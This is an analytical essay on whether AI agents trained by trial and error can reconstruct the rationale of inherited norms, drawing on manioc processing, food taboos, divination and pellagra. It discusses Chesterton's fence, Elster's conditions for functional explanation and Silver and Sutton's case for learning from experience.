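# Whether capable AI agents can reconstruct the rationale of inherited norms

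## Norms that work for reasons their followers do not know

Bitter manioc is a root crop that slowly poisons people who prepare it carelessly. Some peoples of the Amazon have lived on it for thousands of years by using a long preparation whose purpose, on the usual account, they could not have explained. Many inherited rules and routines also seem to have benefits that their followers do not know about, and anyone who drops them finds out late. AI systems pick up such rules from human writing, but some researchers want them to learn mainly from their own experience, which could lead them to revise those rules. The dispute is over whether a capable AI agent could work out why a rule is worth keeping, or would drop some valuable rules before the harm showed.

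### Bitter manioc

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, tells the manioc story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). *How should people approach traditions?*, an online teaching essay, quotes the passage at length. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy tuber that feeds dense populations in drought-prone places. Its bitter varieties grow well even in infertile soil, partly because they contain cyanogenic glucosides, compounds that repel insects and release hydrogen cyanide when someone eats the root. Acute poisoning causes diarrhoea, stomach trouble and vomiting. Chronic poisoning develops over years of eating manioc that tastes fine, and it can cause goitre, neurological damage, weakened immunity or paralysis of the legs.

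The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid and drink it, but they have to let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking and eating them. Henrich charts the cyanogenic content left in each of the three parts after each major step. The work takes up about a quarter of a Tukanoan woman's day, but it is effective. Societies in the Americas that have depended on bitter manioc for millennia show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

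People who grow the milder varieties usually just boil the roots. Boiling also removes most or all of the bitterness from the toxic varieties and prevents the acute symptoms, but not the chronic ones. The toxin that remains is too little to taste or to upset the stomach, but enough to cause harm if a family eats the roots for years.

Henrich then imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who questions the procedure her elders taught her. She concludes that its goal is to remove the bitter taste, since that is the effect she can observe, and she tries leaving steps out. Suppose she tests them one at a time. She skips the two days of waiting, and the food tastes fine and nobody falls ill. She skips the washing, with the same result. As long as she boils the roots at some point, she concludes from each trial that the step she skipped was unnecessary. She ends up with a short recipe and more time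 for her children, but years or decades later her family begins to show the symptoms.

Suppose a woman drops a step from processing manioc, which saves her *s* hours a year but causes a harm *h* that first appears after *T* years. If she judges the change after *W* years, and *W* is smaller than *T*, she will have saved *sW* hours and seen no harm, so she could reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary. This would be true even if *h* were larger or she repeated the trial more carefully. She can't learn about the harm from her neighbours either, because they process their manioc properly and are healthy. The better a practice works, the fewer cases its followers see of the harm it prevents, and the less evidence they have that it does anything.

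A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and sanction one another for breaking. Henrich presents the manioc sequence as a technique, but it is also a norm wherever a household expects its daughters to carry it out in full and scolds them for cutting it short. A food taboo is a clearer example. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, a long blog essay on Henrich's book, retells the case of Fijian women who must not eat sharks during pregnancy. The sharks contain chemicals that can cause birth defects, but the women, when anthropologists pressed them for a reason, settled on the idea that the baby would be born with shark skin. An inherited norm is one that a person acquired from others instead of working it out from experience. A practice has causal opacity when its followers cannot readily tell what its steps do or why they matter. A trial-and-error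 learner is an agent that changes its behaviour according to the outcomes or rewards it experiences itself, as the mother does once she starts experimenting.

The sanction in the definition of a norm matters here. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, uses a thinner notion of a norm, as a mere regularity in behaviour, and argues that people came to learn so strongly from approval and disapproval because learning from consequences can be deadly, slow or inconclusive. A person can die learning from consequences that a mushroom is poisonous. A farmer whose crop fails has lost a year and still cannot say whether the seed, the soil, the weather or the technique was to blame. A scolding comes at once, while the learner is still doing the thing, and does much less harm than poison. The paper acknowledges that scolding only helps if the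 scolder's interests line up reasonably well with the learner's.

### Henrich's case for trusting tradition

Henrich attributes the procedure, which the mother could not have designed herself, to cultural evolution. People copy those who look successful, prestigious and healthy, mostly without deciding to. Over many generations, lucky accidents and small improvements accumulate in what they copy, and the resulting practices solve problems that nobody in the group ever formulated. He argues that natural selection therefore favoured people who trusted inherited practices even when their own judgement disagreed. The mother's ancestors, for example, survived because they questioned the manioc procedure less than she does.

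The best evidence in his book comes from Africa. According to the passage quoted in Alexander's review, the Portuguese brought manioc from South America to West Africa at the beginning of the seventeenth century, but not the methods for processing it. The crop spread fast, but the methods did not reappear consistently, and after several hundred years chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious health problem in Africa. Some groups have evolved effective techniques of their own, which are spreading slowly. So whole populations, with centuries to work and good reason to care, mostly failed to rediscover the kind of processing that the imaginary mother was about to abandon.

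*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives the example of traditional cooks in the Americas, who add wood ash to corn meal. The ash is alkaline and frees niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from the corn, which prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. When asked about the ash, people said it was only their custom and was not necessary. Europeans adopted the corn but ignored the custom. Alexander puts the American toll at three million cases of deficiency disease and up to a hundred thousand deaths. He dates both the scientific explanation and an industrial substitute for the old treatment to 1937.

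Henrich also relies on experiments about copying. The participant watches an adult open a puzzle box containing a toy with a series of pushes, pulls and taps, some of them plainly useless, and then takes a turn. Children and adults copy the useless steps even when they are alone, and even after being told to leave them out, which psychologists call overimitation. The experiments support his claim that people are built to take practices on trust, but they are weaker evidence that this trust is wise, since a person who skipped the useless steps would get the toy sooner.

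Henrich grants in his article that learning abilities that serve people well overall can still produce "all manner of maladaptive practices", so a practice's survival is at most some evidence of its worth. Practitioners may also understand more than he reports. But the manioc argument does not require every tradition to be good for its followers or practitioners to understand so little, because it needs only one valuable practice, one honest experimenter and a harm that comes late.

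### Chesterton's fence

The rule that people usually draw from such cases is older than Henrich's book. G. K. Chesterton set it out in *The Thing* (1929), in the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity". He uses a fence or gate across a road as a simple example of an institution or law. A modern reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses for that very reason and tells him to go away and think. When he can come back and say that he does see the use of the fence, he may be allowed to destroy it.

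People often remember Chesterton's rule in a different form. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces one popular version to a notebook that John F. Kennedy kept in 1945, which advises leaving a fence alone "until you know the reason why it was put up". This version concerns why the fence was built, whereas Chesterton's passage concerns what the fence is used for. If the manioc procedure grew by accident and imitation, nobody had a reason for creating it, though there is an excellent reason to keep it. An agent that insisted on finding the founder's intention would be searching for something that does not exist.

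Chesterton's rule requires reformers to explain a norm's purpose before they remove it, and he assumes that those who think about it will find the answer in a fair number of cases. The mother did think about it, and her answer, that the steps remove the bitterness, was correct but incomplete. Under the rule, she could now drop the steps, or at least those that do nothing for the taste. The rule protects a norm from reformers who see no use in it, but it is much less help when they find one use and assume it is the only one.

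### How an AI model inherits norms, and how it might lose them

A language model gets its norms from people in two stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. That writing is full of advice, praise, blame and procedure, and a model cannot predict it well without picking up what people expect of one another. Training on a recipe that includes two days of waiting makes the model more likely to include the wait in its own recipes, whether or not the page gives the reason. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its own attempts, which makes the approved kind of answer more likely. A Tukanoan daughter inherits norms in much the same way, by absorbing what her elders do and by meeting their approval or disapproval.

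Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this way of training limits how capable a system can become. Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed recipe or treatment before anyone has seen what it does. A system trained this way can never find a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded rewards" instead, which are signals from the environment such as heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, or a diner's report that the cake was tasty. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International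 Mathematical Olympiad.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that inherited beliefs should be open to revision. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, and one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago in terms of God. People moved beyond these ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments. The paper argues that an agent must likewise be able to test what it has inherited against reality, or it will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is hard to dispute as an account of physics, but the examples are all beliefs that were wrong, whereas with manioc the inherited behaviour was right and the experiment was misleading.

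Suppose an agent of this kind worked in the Tukanoan kitchen with no knowledge of cyanide, and learned from rewards such as the family's free time, their reports on the food and their health from month to month. Dropping steps from the manioc recipe would give the family more free time without changing the other signals, so the agent would drop them. AlphaProof avoids this problem because a proof checker rejects a bad step at once, whereas the harm from a bad manioc recipe takes years to appear. A human rater who marked down "just boil it" would have stopped the change on the first day, even without being able to say what was wrong with it. Silver and Sutton observe that feedback from human experts took the place of value functions, which are a machine's learned estimates of future reward. They want to get away from this human prejudgement, but here it is the only part of the system that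 carries any information about the recipe's effects after twenty years.

Silver and Sutton's paper suggests several replies. The agents it describes would live in long streams of experience, pursue goals over months or years, and accept short-term losses for long-term success. They would build world models, which predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. If a reward turned out to be badly chosen, signs of human concern could be used to correct it. In the kitchen example, that correction would come too late, because nobody is concerned until someone's legs fail. Longer streams of experience do help, but the agent still has to wait for the harm to appear. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs trials that can't be finished overnight. The world model is the strongest reply, provided that it already contains the relevant chemistry or can be used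 to derive it.

Both men have since started companies based on the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes the company as a bet on systems that learn from experience instead of human data. By September 2026, it was valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

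### Two theses

The kitchen agent failed because it knew no chemistry, whereas any current language model has read about cyanide. One side of the debate says this difference matters a great deal. According to the thesis of learner-relative opacity, a norm is opaque only to a learner with given knowledge, data and computing power, never in itself. The manioc steps baffled the mother but would not baffle a toxicologist, who can measure the cyanide left in the starch in an afternoon instead of waiting twenty years for a goitre. The maize custom was likewise opaque only until 1937.

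The other side holds that some norms have undiscoverable value, a benefit that no learner could detect within its feasible horizon. That horizon is set by the time, data and risk available to the learner before it must decide whether to keep the norm. Alexander ends his review close to this position. He warns that if people are tempted to keep only the traditions they think matter, somebody will then show that one of the discarded traditions was important.

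The two theses could both be true. Whether a norm's rationale is opaque could always depend on the learner, even if every learner that exists in the next fifty years will be unable to find the reasons for some norms. The two camps disagree about how many valuable norms are like this, and so about how much an agent should defer to a norm when its best efforts have found no reason for it.

The accounts lead to different predictions about manioc. If opacity is entirely learner-relative, an advanced agent keeps the steps that lower the cyanide and can explain what would happen to a family that skipped them. For a mild variety, it just boils the roots, whereas a cook who followed the full procedure on trust would spend a quarter of her day on unnecessary work. It also switches to an easier process if that process removes the cyanide equally well.

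Someone who believes that norms can have undiscoverable value can accept this account of the cyanide, since chemists have found it and published the explanation. The remaining worry is that a step with no effect on the cyanide might do some other good, slower or more diffuse, that nobody has recorded. An agent with an excellent explanation of the procedure would drop that step because the explanation gives it no role, just as the mother dropped steps that had no effect on the bitter taste.

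## What counts as reconstructing a rationale

An agent that keeps some of the manioc steps and drops others is acting on an explanation of what the steps are for, so much depends on how good that explanation is. It also matters what the explanation is about, because "the reason" for a norm can mean four different things.

### Four meanings of "the reason"

Someone who asks why a norm exists may be asking about its origin (the events that brought it about) or the reasons its followers give for it. They may also be asking about its function, the effect that explains why the norm persists, whether or not anyone knows of that effect. Or they may be asking about its justification or rationale, the considerations that make the norm worth following now.

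According to Henrich, the manioc procedure began as copied accidents, and the people who followed it could not say what it was for. Manioc is an easy case because the procedure's function, preventing slow poisoning, is also its rationale for a family that lives on bitter manioc. If the family switches to a mild variety, preventing poisoning still explains why the procedure survived, but the family no longer has a reason to follow it.

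A norm's function can even count against following it. Hong's *Divination*, a 2025 survey of theories about fortune-telling and omens, describes Mesopotamian kings who employed professional diviners to read the omens in favour of their rule. If the diviners stayed employed because of this service, a subject of the king who found that out would know the function of heeding omens and have less reason to heed them.

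An agent deciding whether to keep a norm therefore needs to know its rationale, but not its origin. The followers' own reasons are worth hearing even when they are false, since they may point towards the right effect. For example, the Fijian women who feared that their babies would have shark skin were right to worry about their babies, although that particular fear was false.

### Free-floating rationales

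A norm could have a reason that nobody has ever had in mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this idea in the 1980s and called such reasons "free-floating rationales". For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick then gets all the food, but the chick does not know this, and nobody did until biologists worked it out. Dennett held that the reason was there all along, just as asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists.

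One objection is that the notion of a rationale is redundant. Once a biologist has described a behaviour and the selection that favoured it, saying that the behaviour also has a "rationale" adds no further predictions. That may be right, but the debate about norms needs only the weaker assumption that there is a fact about what would happen without the norm, even before anyone states it. Both sides of the debate make this assumption.

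Cuckoo chicks that failed to clear the nest left fewer descendants, so a biologist who sees an elaborate and demanding habit in a bird can reasonably presume that it has a function. Many social scientists have presumed the same about customs, but this is harder to justify. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a short summary of an essay by the social theorist Jon Elster, states the strong form of this presumption as "Malinowski's principle", after the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski: all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them, whether or not anyone intends or recognises those consequences. Elster rejects the principle in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He argues that societies have no general mechanism corresponding to natural selection, so we can't infer that an institution's hidden benefits typically maintain it.

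### Elster's conditions

Elster does allow functional explanations, provided that they meet five conditions. A benefit explains why a norm persists in a group only if:

1. The norm really has the effect in question.
2. The effect is good for the group.
3. The people who follow the norm do not intend the effect.
4. The group that benefits does not recognise the effect, or at least does not realise that the norm produces it.
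5. The effect maintains the norm through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

The conditions about intention and recognition separate functional explanations from ordinary ones. If people keep a rule because they know what it does for them, their knowledge explains the rule and there is no hidden function to look for.

On Henrich's account, the manioc procedure meets the first four conditions. The feedback could come from people's habit of copying healthy neighbours. This is the right kind of mechanism, but showing that it actually operated among the Tukanoans would take further evidence.

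People who tell stories about the hidden wisdom of customs usually describe a useful effect but leave out the feedback by which that effect keeps the custom going. Usefulness alone cannot sustain a custom. Sometimes they do not even establish that the custom has that effect.

Elster also objects to defending a functional explanation by appealing to long-run benefits. He criticizes a kind of Marxist account in which the state acts against capitalists now to serve their long-run interests. If the state survived only because of its effects on capitalists, he replies, the early harm would end it before the later benefits arrived. Only someone who plans can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Similarly, if a norm brings a benefit only after a hundred years, something else must have kept people following it until then. Habit and scolding could have done so, but then they explain why the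 norm survived, and its survival is no longer evidence of the benefit unless groups that kept the norm outlasted groups that dropped it.

For an agent that only wants to know whether to keep a norm, a real effect worth having is enough for a rationale. If washing the roots removes cyanide, that is a reason to wash them, whatever kept the habit going. Feedback matters for benefits the agent has not found. Where a feedback loop exists, a norm's long survival is some evidence that it does something useful, possibly something besides the known benefit. Without a loop, survival is very little evidence of usefulness, so an agent that has checked the known effects has less reason to worry that it has missed a benefit.

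### Grades of reconstruction

An agent can know more or less about a norm's rationale, and it helps to have names for the grades.

| Grade | What the agent can do | In the case of manioc |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Give an explanation that someone has published | States that the steps remove cyanide |
| Proposing | Come up with an explanation that fits the known facts | Suggests, without having read it, that the two days of waiting let a poison escape |
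| Excluding | Show why rival explanations fail | Points out that boiling alone removes the bitterness, so taste cannot account for the waiting |
| Predicting | Say what would follow if people dropped the norm or circumstances changed | Expects illness after years of merely boiled bitter roots, and none with a mild variety |
| Evaluating | Judge whether the effect is worth its cost | Weighs a quarter of a woman's day against the illness it prevents |

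Reconstructing a rationale means understanding it well enough to say what would happen if the norm were dropped or the circumstances changed, so it begins with prediction. Henrich's imaginary mother proposed an explanation and predicted from it that nothing would happen if she dropped the norm, but she never ruled out the possibility that something would happen later.

The grades need not come in this order. A doctor with good records might predict, without knowing why, that people who skip a step will fall ill. Evaluating also differs in kind from the other tasks, because a household can't learn how much a quarter of a day is worth to it by measuring cyanide.

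Learner-relative opacity, as a claim about what is possible, requires only that some learner with enough knowledge, data and computing power could reach the right prediction. But people attach to it the practical hope that capable AI agents will keep the valuable norms for the right reasons. To fulfill that hope, those agents would have to predict and evaluate correctly, within their feasible horizon, for nearly every norm that matters.

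A defender of undiscoverable value can concede that a language model will repeat or propose a rationale for any norm. She claims that for some valuable norms, no learner reaches the correct prediction in time, so even many eloquent essays on the purposes of customs would not refute her.

### The pig taboo

Pork makes up more than a third of the world's meat, but about two billion people follow religions that explicitly prohibit it, according to *On the Origin of the Pork Taboo* (Archaeology, 2025). Both the Hebrew Bible and the Koran contain the ban, and scholars have struggled for centuries to explain it.

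A popular explanation for the Jewish ban on pork is that it prevented trichinosis, a disease people catch from a worm in undercooked pork. One objection is that Europeans did not recognise the danger from the worm until 1860. This is good evidence that fear of the worm was nobody's reason for the ban, but avoiding the worm could still have been the ban's function, since a ban can serve a function that nobody recognises. *Externality and Taboo*, an article on the economics of such bans, gives a better objection, which it credits to the anthropologist Marvin Harris. Cows, sheep and goats carry anthrax, which makes them more dangerous to eat than pigs, yet Jewish law allows all three. If sickness had produced the ban, it should have fallen on those animals first, unless their milk, wool and labour made up for the risk, in which case disease is not the whole explanation.

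Harris had an ecological explanation of his own. In *Cultural taboos, Marvin Harris, and The Abominable Pig*, Sorensen explains that Harris thought cultural practices emerge from a society's material needs and conditions rather than from ideology alone. Eat This Newsletter's *More pork* (2025) gives pigs' need for water and shade to keep cool as the core of Harris's view. *Forbidden Flesh*, a reader's summary of one of his chapters, adds the economics: populations with limited resources got the most calories from growing crops, and pigs cost more to raise than any other domesticated animal. Pigs also give no milk or wool and do not pull ploughs. Harris thought they still had to be forbidden because pork is delicious, and people would otherwise have been tempted to keep raising a few pigs, to the detriment of the whole community.

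The anthropologist Mary Douglas offered a symbolic account of the Israelite ban on pork in 1966. She argued that people treat as unclean whatever doesn't fit their classification of the world. The animals that the Israelites ate had cloven hooves and chewed the cud. The pig has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, so it falls between the categories.

To some extent, Douglas and Harris were answering different questions. Douglas explains how the ban made sense to the people who kept it, while Harris explains what it did for them, and they could both be right. They disagree when each claims to explain why the ban lasted. Harris then needs evidence that communities that banned pigs did better and that this kept the ban in force. Douglas doesn't need to show a benefit, since a rule might last merely because it fits how people already think. But she does have to explain why an animal that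 falls between categories should disgust anyone, because the Lele of the Congo, whom she studied, have a cult that reveres one such animal, the pangolin.

Behaviour alone cannot decide between the two accounts, because both fit a household that eats no pork. (Researchers create the same ambiguity on purpose in training experiments where one behaviour fits two rationales.) Testing what each account predicts about other cases is more informative. If cost explains the ban, it should be strong where pigs are expensive to keep and weak where water and forest are plentiful. But people in the hot cities of Bronze Age Mesopotamia kept pigs, and Muslims in rainy Indonesia keep the ban, so cost does not reliably predict whether people ban pork. Douglas's account predicts that other animals with only one of the two marks should also be forbidden. Leviticus does forbid the camel and the hare, which it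 describes as chewing the cud but lacking the cloven hoof. This supports her account less than it appears to, because she took the classification from the same chapter that contains the bans.

Much of this is irrelevant to an observant family in a modern city, who have no herd to keep cool. If the difficulty of keeping pigs cool were the entire rationale, they could start buying pork and nothing bad would follow. In fact, they would be breaking with their community and, as they see it, disobeying God. Perhaps the value of such a norm never lay in its content. Either way, the family could accept everything Harris wrote and still have good reason to keep the ban, and an agent that mistook the function Harris proposes for the family's rationale would give them bad advice.

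### Naskapi divination

The Naskapi, a hunting people of the Labrador peninsula, traditionally used a caribou's shoulder blade to decide where to look for caribou. They heated the bone over hot coals until it cracked and scorched, then held it in a set orientation and read the pattern as a kind of map. *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), a blog post, quotes Henrich's description of the practice.

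In 1957 the anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that the ritual worked as a randomising device. *Randomized Algorithms in “Primitive” Cultures* quotes the core of his argument: if hunters and animals each react to what the other does, hunters may gain a lot by avoiding a fixed pattern. People are bad at avoiding patterns on purpose because they tend to go back to where they last succeeded, but the cracks in a heated bone don't depend on where earlier hunts succeeded.

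Suppose there are two valleys, and the herd avoids whichever one the hunters visited last. Hunters who always return to the valley where they made their last kill will find it empty. If they toss a coin instead, they will find the herd half the time, as long as the herd can't predict the coin. Now suppose that the caribou ignore the hunters and spend 80% of their days in the northern valley. Hunters who always go north will succeed 80% of the time, while tossing a coin will still succeed only 50% of the time, so the ritual would reduce their catch. Randomising therefore helps only if the animals respond to the hunters.

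Moore's idea is clever, and it became popular. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination*, noted that editors had reprinted the article many times and that introductory textbooks discussed it at length. But they argued that the hunters did not randomise, because people steer divination, openly or not, towards what they would have chosen anyway, and that caribou populations do not rise and fall with human hunting. They also found no evidence from other cultures that random devices in divination lead to random hunting or gathering, and they accused Moore of teleology, that is, of treating a supposed benefit as if it explained the practice.

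The point about steering is the more damaging of the two about the Naskapi. If the hunters chose the answer, the norm did not have the effect that Moore attributed to it, and his account fails Elster's first condition. *Randomized Algorithms in "Primitive" Cultures* quotes an ethnographic description that leaves plenty of room for steering, in which "imagination" finds rivers, lakes, trails, camps and animals in the burnt marks. A fixed orientation for the bone would limit this freedom without removing it. The point about caribou numbers is less decisive. Moore needs animals that change their movements to avoid hunters, and caribou might do that even if hunting did not affect their numbers, though it was up to Moore to show that they changed their movements in this way.

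His account also leaves out part of the practice. RRN's *shoulder blade*, a museum catalogue record, reports that the Montagnais of Lake St. John, a neighbouring people, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as about hunting. Illness does not anticipate people's choices, and a random weather forecast is no better than an honest guess.

Scholars have proposed many other explanations. Hong reviews theories that divination settles disputes, legitimises rulers, calms anxiety or brings out intuitions people already have. Scholars have described it as both relieving and causing anxiety. Hong prefers the commonsense view that people consult diviners to find things out, and that divination seems more reliable than it is partly because people report successes more often than failures.

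A practice might also last without any hidden benefit. The experiment in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* gives some support to this. Costly and ineffective solutions persisted because they had a subjective appeal, in this case from visual similarity. The researchers offer the result only as a proof of concept, and they suspect that divination appeals to people in other ways that they did not test. Still, a reconstruction has to rule out the possibility that the practice has no function.

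Moore therefore reached the grade of proposing, and his proposal was unusually good, but Vollweiler and Sanchez showed that he had not reached the next grade. Henrich still retold the story in 2016 as a likely example of hidden wisdom. The books and web pages used to train an AI model probably contain Moore's explanation far more often than the rebuttal, so even a model that only repeats a published explanation may repeat a false one.

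### Exposing a false rationale

Hong reports the complaint that most modern theories of divination rationalise the practice after the fact. A language model can do this at no cost and for any norm. The trouble can be put as a piece of probability. How much a convincing story should raise one's confidence in a rationale depends on the ratio

P(convincing story | the rationale is true) / P(convincing story | the rationale is false).

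If a reasoner is fluent enough to find a convincing story either way, both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is then also close to 1, so hearing the story should barely change anyone's confidence.

A researcher can test a model's reasoning by asking it why a people forbids some practice and, in a separate conversation, why the same people in the same place requires it. If the two answers are equally persuasive, the model's explanations don't indicate which norm is sensible. The setting has to stay the same because opposite rules can both make sense in different climates.

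A particular rationale should be tested against facts that the reasoner did not use to construct it. The failures in the two cases suggest checking whether the norm has the claimed effect and whether the rationale explains the awkward parts of the practice, such as the ban on eating camel or the questions about illness. Places where people adopted a practice without the norm are especially useful for such tests. When manioc reached Africa and maize reached Europe without the customs for preparing them, disease followed, as the chemical explanations predict. Predicting these outbreaks does not count in a model's favor if its training text described them, so a fair test would need cases from outside that text.

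A log of several hunting seasons would have done much to test Moore's account of the Naskapi ritual, without anyone having to give the ritual up. Before each reading, the hunters would tell an observer where they planned to go. The observer would then record where the bone indicated, where the hunters went and whether they found caribou. If the bone nearly always indicated the place they had planned to go, Moore was wrong about the effect. If it often indicated a different place and the hunters followed it, their catches would begin to show whether that helped.

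## The argument that opacity depends on the learner

Someone who kept a log of several hunting seasons could find out what the Naskapi ritual did, even if the hunters could not tell. The case for learner-relative opacity generalises from examples like this. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If following a norm brings a benefit, then something about following it causes that benefit.
2. Causes leave evidence, such as a chemical in the food or a difference in health between two villages.
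3. Evidence that one learner cannot find or interpret is open to another learner with more knowledge, data or computing power.
4. Therefore, a capable enough agent can work out the norm's rationale.

Few people would reject the first premise. It doesn't specify the cause, so it allows for norms that help only because everyone in a group follows the same one.

The second premise is less secure. Evidence can vanish before anyone looks for it, and some evidence exists only if somebody breaks the norm. If every household had always prepared maize in the traditional way, no doctor would have seen the disease this prevents. Defenders of the argument can reply that a norm produces its benefit through a series of steps, and that a learner can look for evidence at any step, for example by measuring the cyanide left in a manioc root.

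The third premise lumps together resources that can't always replace one another. Suppose a cook wonders whether a step in a recipe is useless or prevents an illness that takes twenty years to appear. Her observations from the first year, D, are equally likely on both hypotheses, so

P(useless | D) / P(preventive | D) = P(useless) / P(preventive).

Thinking longer or more cleverly about those observations doesn't change the odds. To do better, she needs different data, or background knowledge about poisons that makes one hypothesis more plausible from the start. Henrich's stories of lost European explorers, which Alexander retells in *Book Review*, illustrate the same point. The explorers were intelligent, and many were educated and had experience of the wilderness, but they had very little of the relevant knowledge and starved among edible plants, or in parts of the Arctic that the Inuit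 considered rich.

### Opacity as a relation

Causal opacity is defined in relation to the people who follow a practice, so a claim that a norm is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

Suppose a learner has background knowledge K, data D, and limits B on time, computing power and risk. A norm is opaque to that learner if the learner cannot use K and D, within B, to predict correctly what would happen if people dropped the norm. A new instrument or set of records can make the norm transparent to the same learner.

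The premises could be true even if no single learner could work out the rationale of every valuable norm, just as every lock can have a key even if no single key opens them all. The premises also don't establish how large B is for any AI system that people actually build.

### Maize and pellagra

The custom of treating maize with alkali shows how a norm's opacity can change as learners gain knowledge. In the Mexican version, Alexander writes, cooks soaked the grain in a solution of ground-up burnt seashells. Europeans and Americans went without the custom for four hundred years, and those who ate little but maize risked pellagra.

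Most of the niacin in maize is bound to larger molecules, which alkali can break apart but human digestion can't. People didn't need to know this to follow the custom, and different learners could have worked out different parts of the explanation.

| Learner | What the learner had to go on | What the learner could have worked out |
|---|---|---|
| A Mexican cook before the Spanish conquest | Treated maize and neighbours without pellagra | Nothing about a disease she had never seen |
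| A well-travelled European doctor in the eighteenth or nineteenth century | Reports of pellagra among Europeans who lived on maize, and of Mexicans who lived on it without pellagra | That something in the Mexican way of life protected people, possibly the cooking |
| A doctor in the 1910s who could change his patients' diets | Patients who recovered when they ate better | That a poor diet caused the disease |
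| A chemist in 1937 | The discovery that niacin was the missing vitamin | How to prevent pellagra without the custom |
| A chemist some decades later | An account of how maize holds its niacin and how alkali frees it | Why the custom worked, and what would happen to people who dropped it |

Anyone with good reports from Mexico and Europe could have noticed the difference and tried the Mexican way of cooking, without knowing any chemistry. Mexicans also ate beans and lived in a different climate, so other explanations would have remained, but a trial in one Italian village might have settled the matter. The evidence was therefore available for generations before 1937, scattered among people who never put it together. An AI model that has read the reports of both travellers and doctors is well placed to find such connections.

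The doctor of the 1910s is Joseph Goldberger of the United States Public Health Service. He showed that a change of diet could prevent and cure pellagra about two decades before anyone identified the missing vitamin. He could predict who would fall ill but could not say exactly why.

The chemist of 1937 could easily have misjudged the custom. If he had measured all the niacin in maize before and after soaking, he would have found no increase, because burnt seashells contain no niacin. He might then have concluded that the soaking did nothing to prevent pellagra, and given a Mexican cook bad advice despite knowing far more about the disease than she did.

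He could still have prevented the disease by adding niacin to flour. A learner can therefore sometimes replace a norm without understanding it, if it knows which problem the norm solves. But the traditional soaking also adds calcium, which flour enriched only with niacin would lack.

### Fish taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich (2010) found that Fijian taboos on eating certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding target the most toxic marine species. The taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and by 60% while she is breastfeeding.

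The women agreed closely about what to avoid and when, but not about why. The Scholar's Stage, a blog on history and politics, quotes Henrich's account of the interviews. Many women said they didn't know and seemed to find the question odd. Others said it was the custom. Some thought a baby would have smelly joints if its mother ate moray eel. Henrich thought the women had made up many of these reasons because he asked for them.

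A learner relying on health records alone would need data on many pregnancies to see the taboo's benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pregnant women would suffer fish poisoning without the taboo and 7% with it, a 30% reduction. A study would need about 1,350 pregnancies with the taboo and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If breastfeeding women ran the same 10% risk without the taboo, the larger reduction for them would require only about 280 women in each group. No woman sees that many pregnancies in her own village, and if the whole village keeps the taboo, she has no group to compare against. A national health service could collect the data within a few years. A laboratory could instead test the fish for toxins, which requires no data on pregnancies.

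Other Fijians seem to know a good deal about the danger. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji*, which draws on a workshop and interviews, lists the species that local people consider toxic, including the moray eel. Participants said that one kind of moray may be toxic all year and another only in the season of an edible sea worm, and that the poison is in a black spot on the backbone. These details may not all be correct, and the list doesn't show whether pregnant women connect them with the taboo. But a woman who knows that morays can poison anybody has a sensible reason to avoid them during pregnancy, even if the reason she gives an anthropologist is about smelly joints. The taboo may have been less opaque to Fijians than Henrich's interviews suggest, and fishers may have understood it better than the women who had to keep it.

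### How much practitioners understand

Researchers disagree about how well people understand the technologies they inherit. According to the "cognitive niche" hypothesis, people invent and pass on complex technologies because they understand how the technologies work. According to the "cultural niche" hypothesis, small improvements pile up over generations among people who mostly do not understand them.

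Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the second idea in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lay. French university students took turns in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and each new student saw the previous student's last two settings and how well they had worked.

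Across fourteen such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to about 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was around 154. To test the students' understanding of the wheel, the researchers also showed each of them ten pairs of wheels and asked which would reach the bottom first. Scores did not improve, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

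In another fourteen chains, students could also write a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than students without a theory, but they understood the other factor worse. They had mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they rarely saw what else could make a difference.

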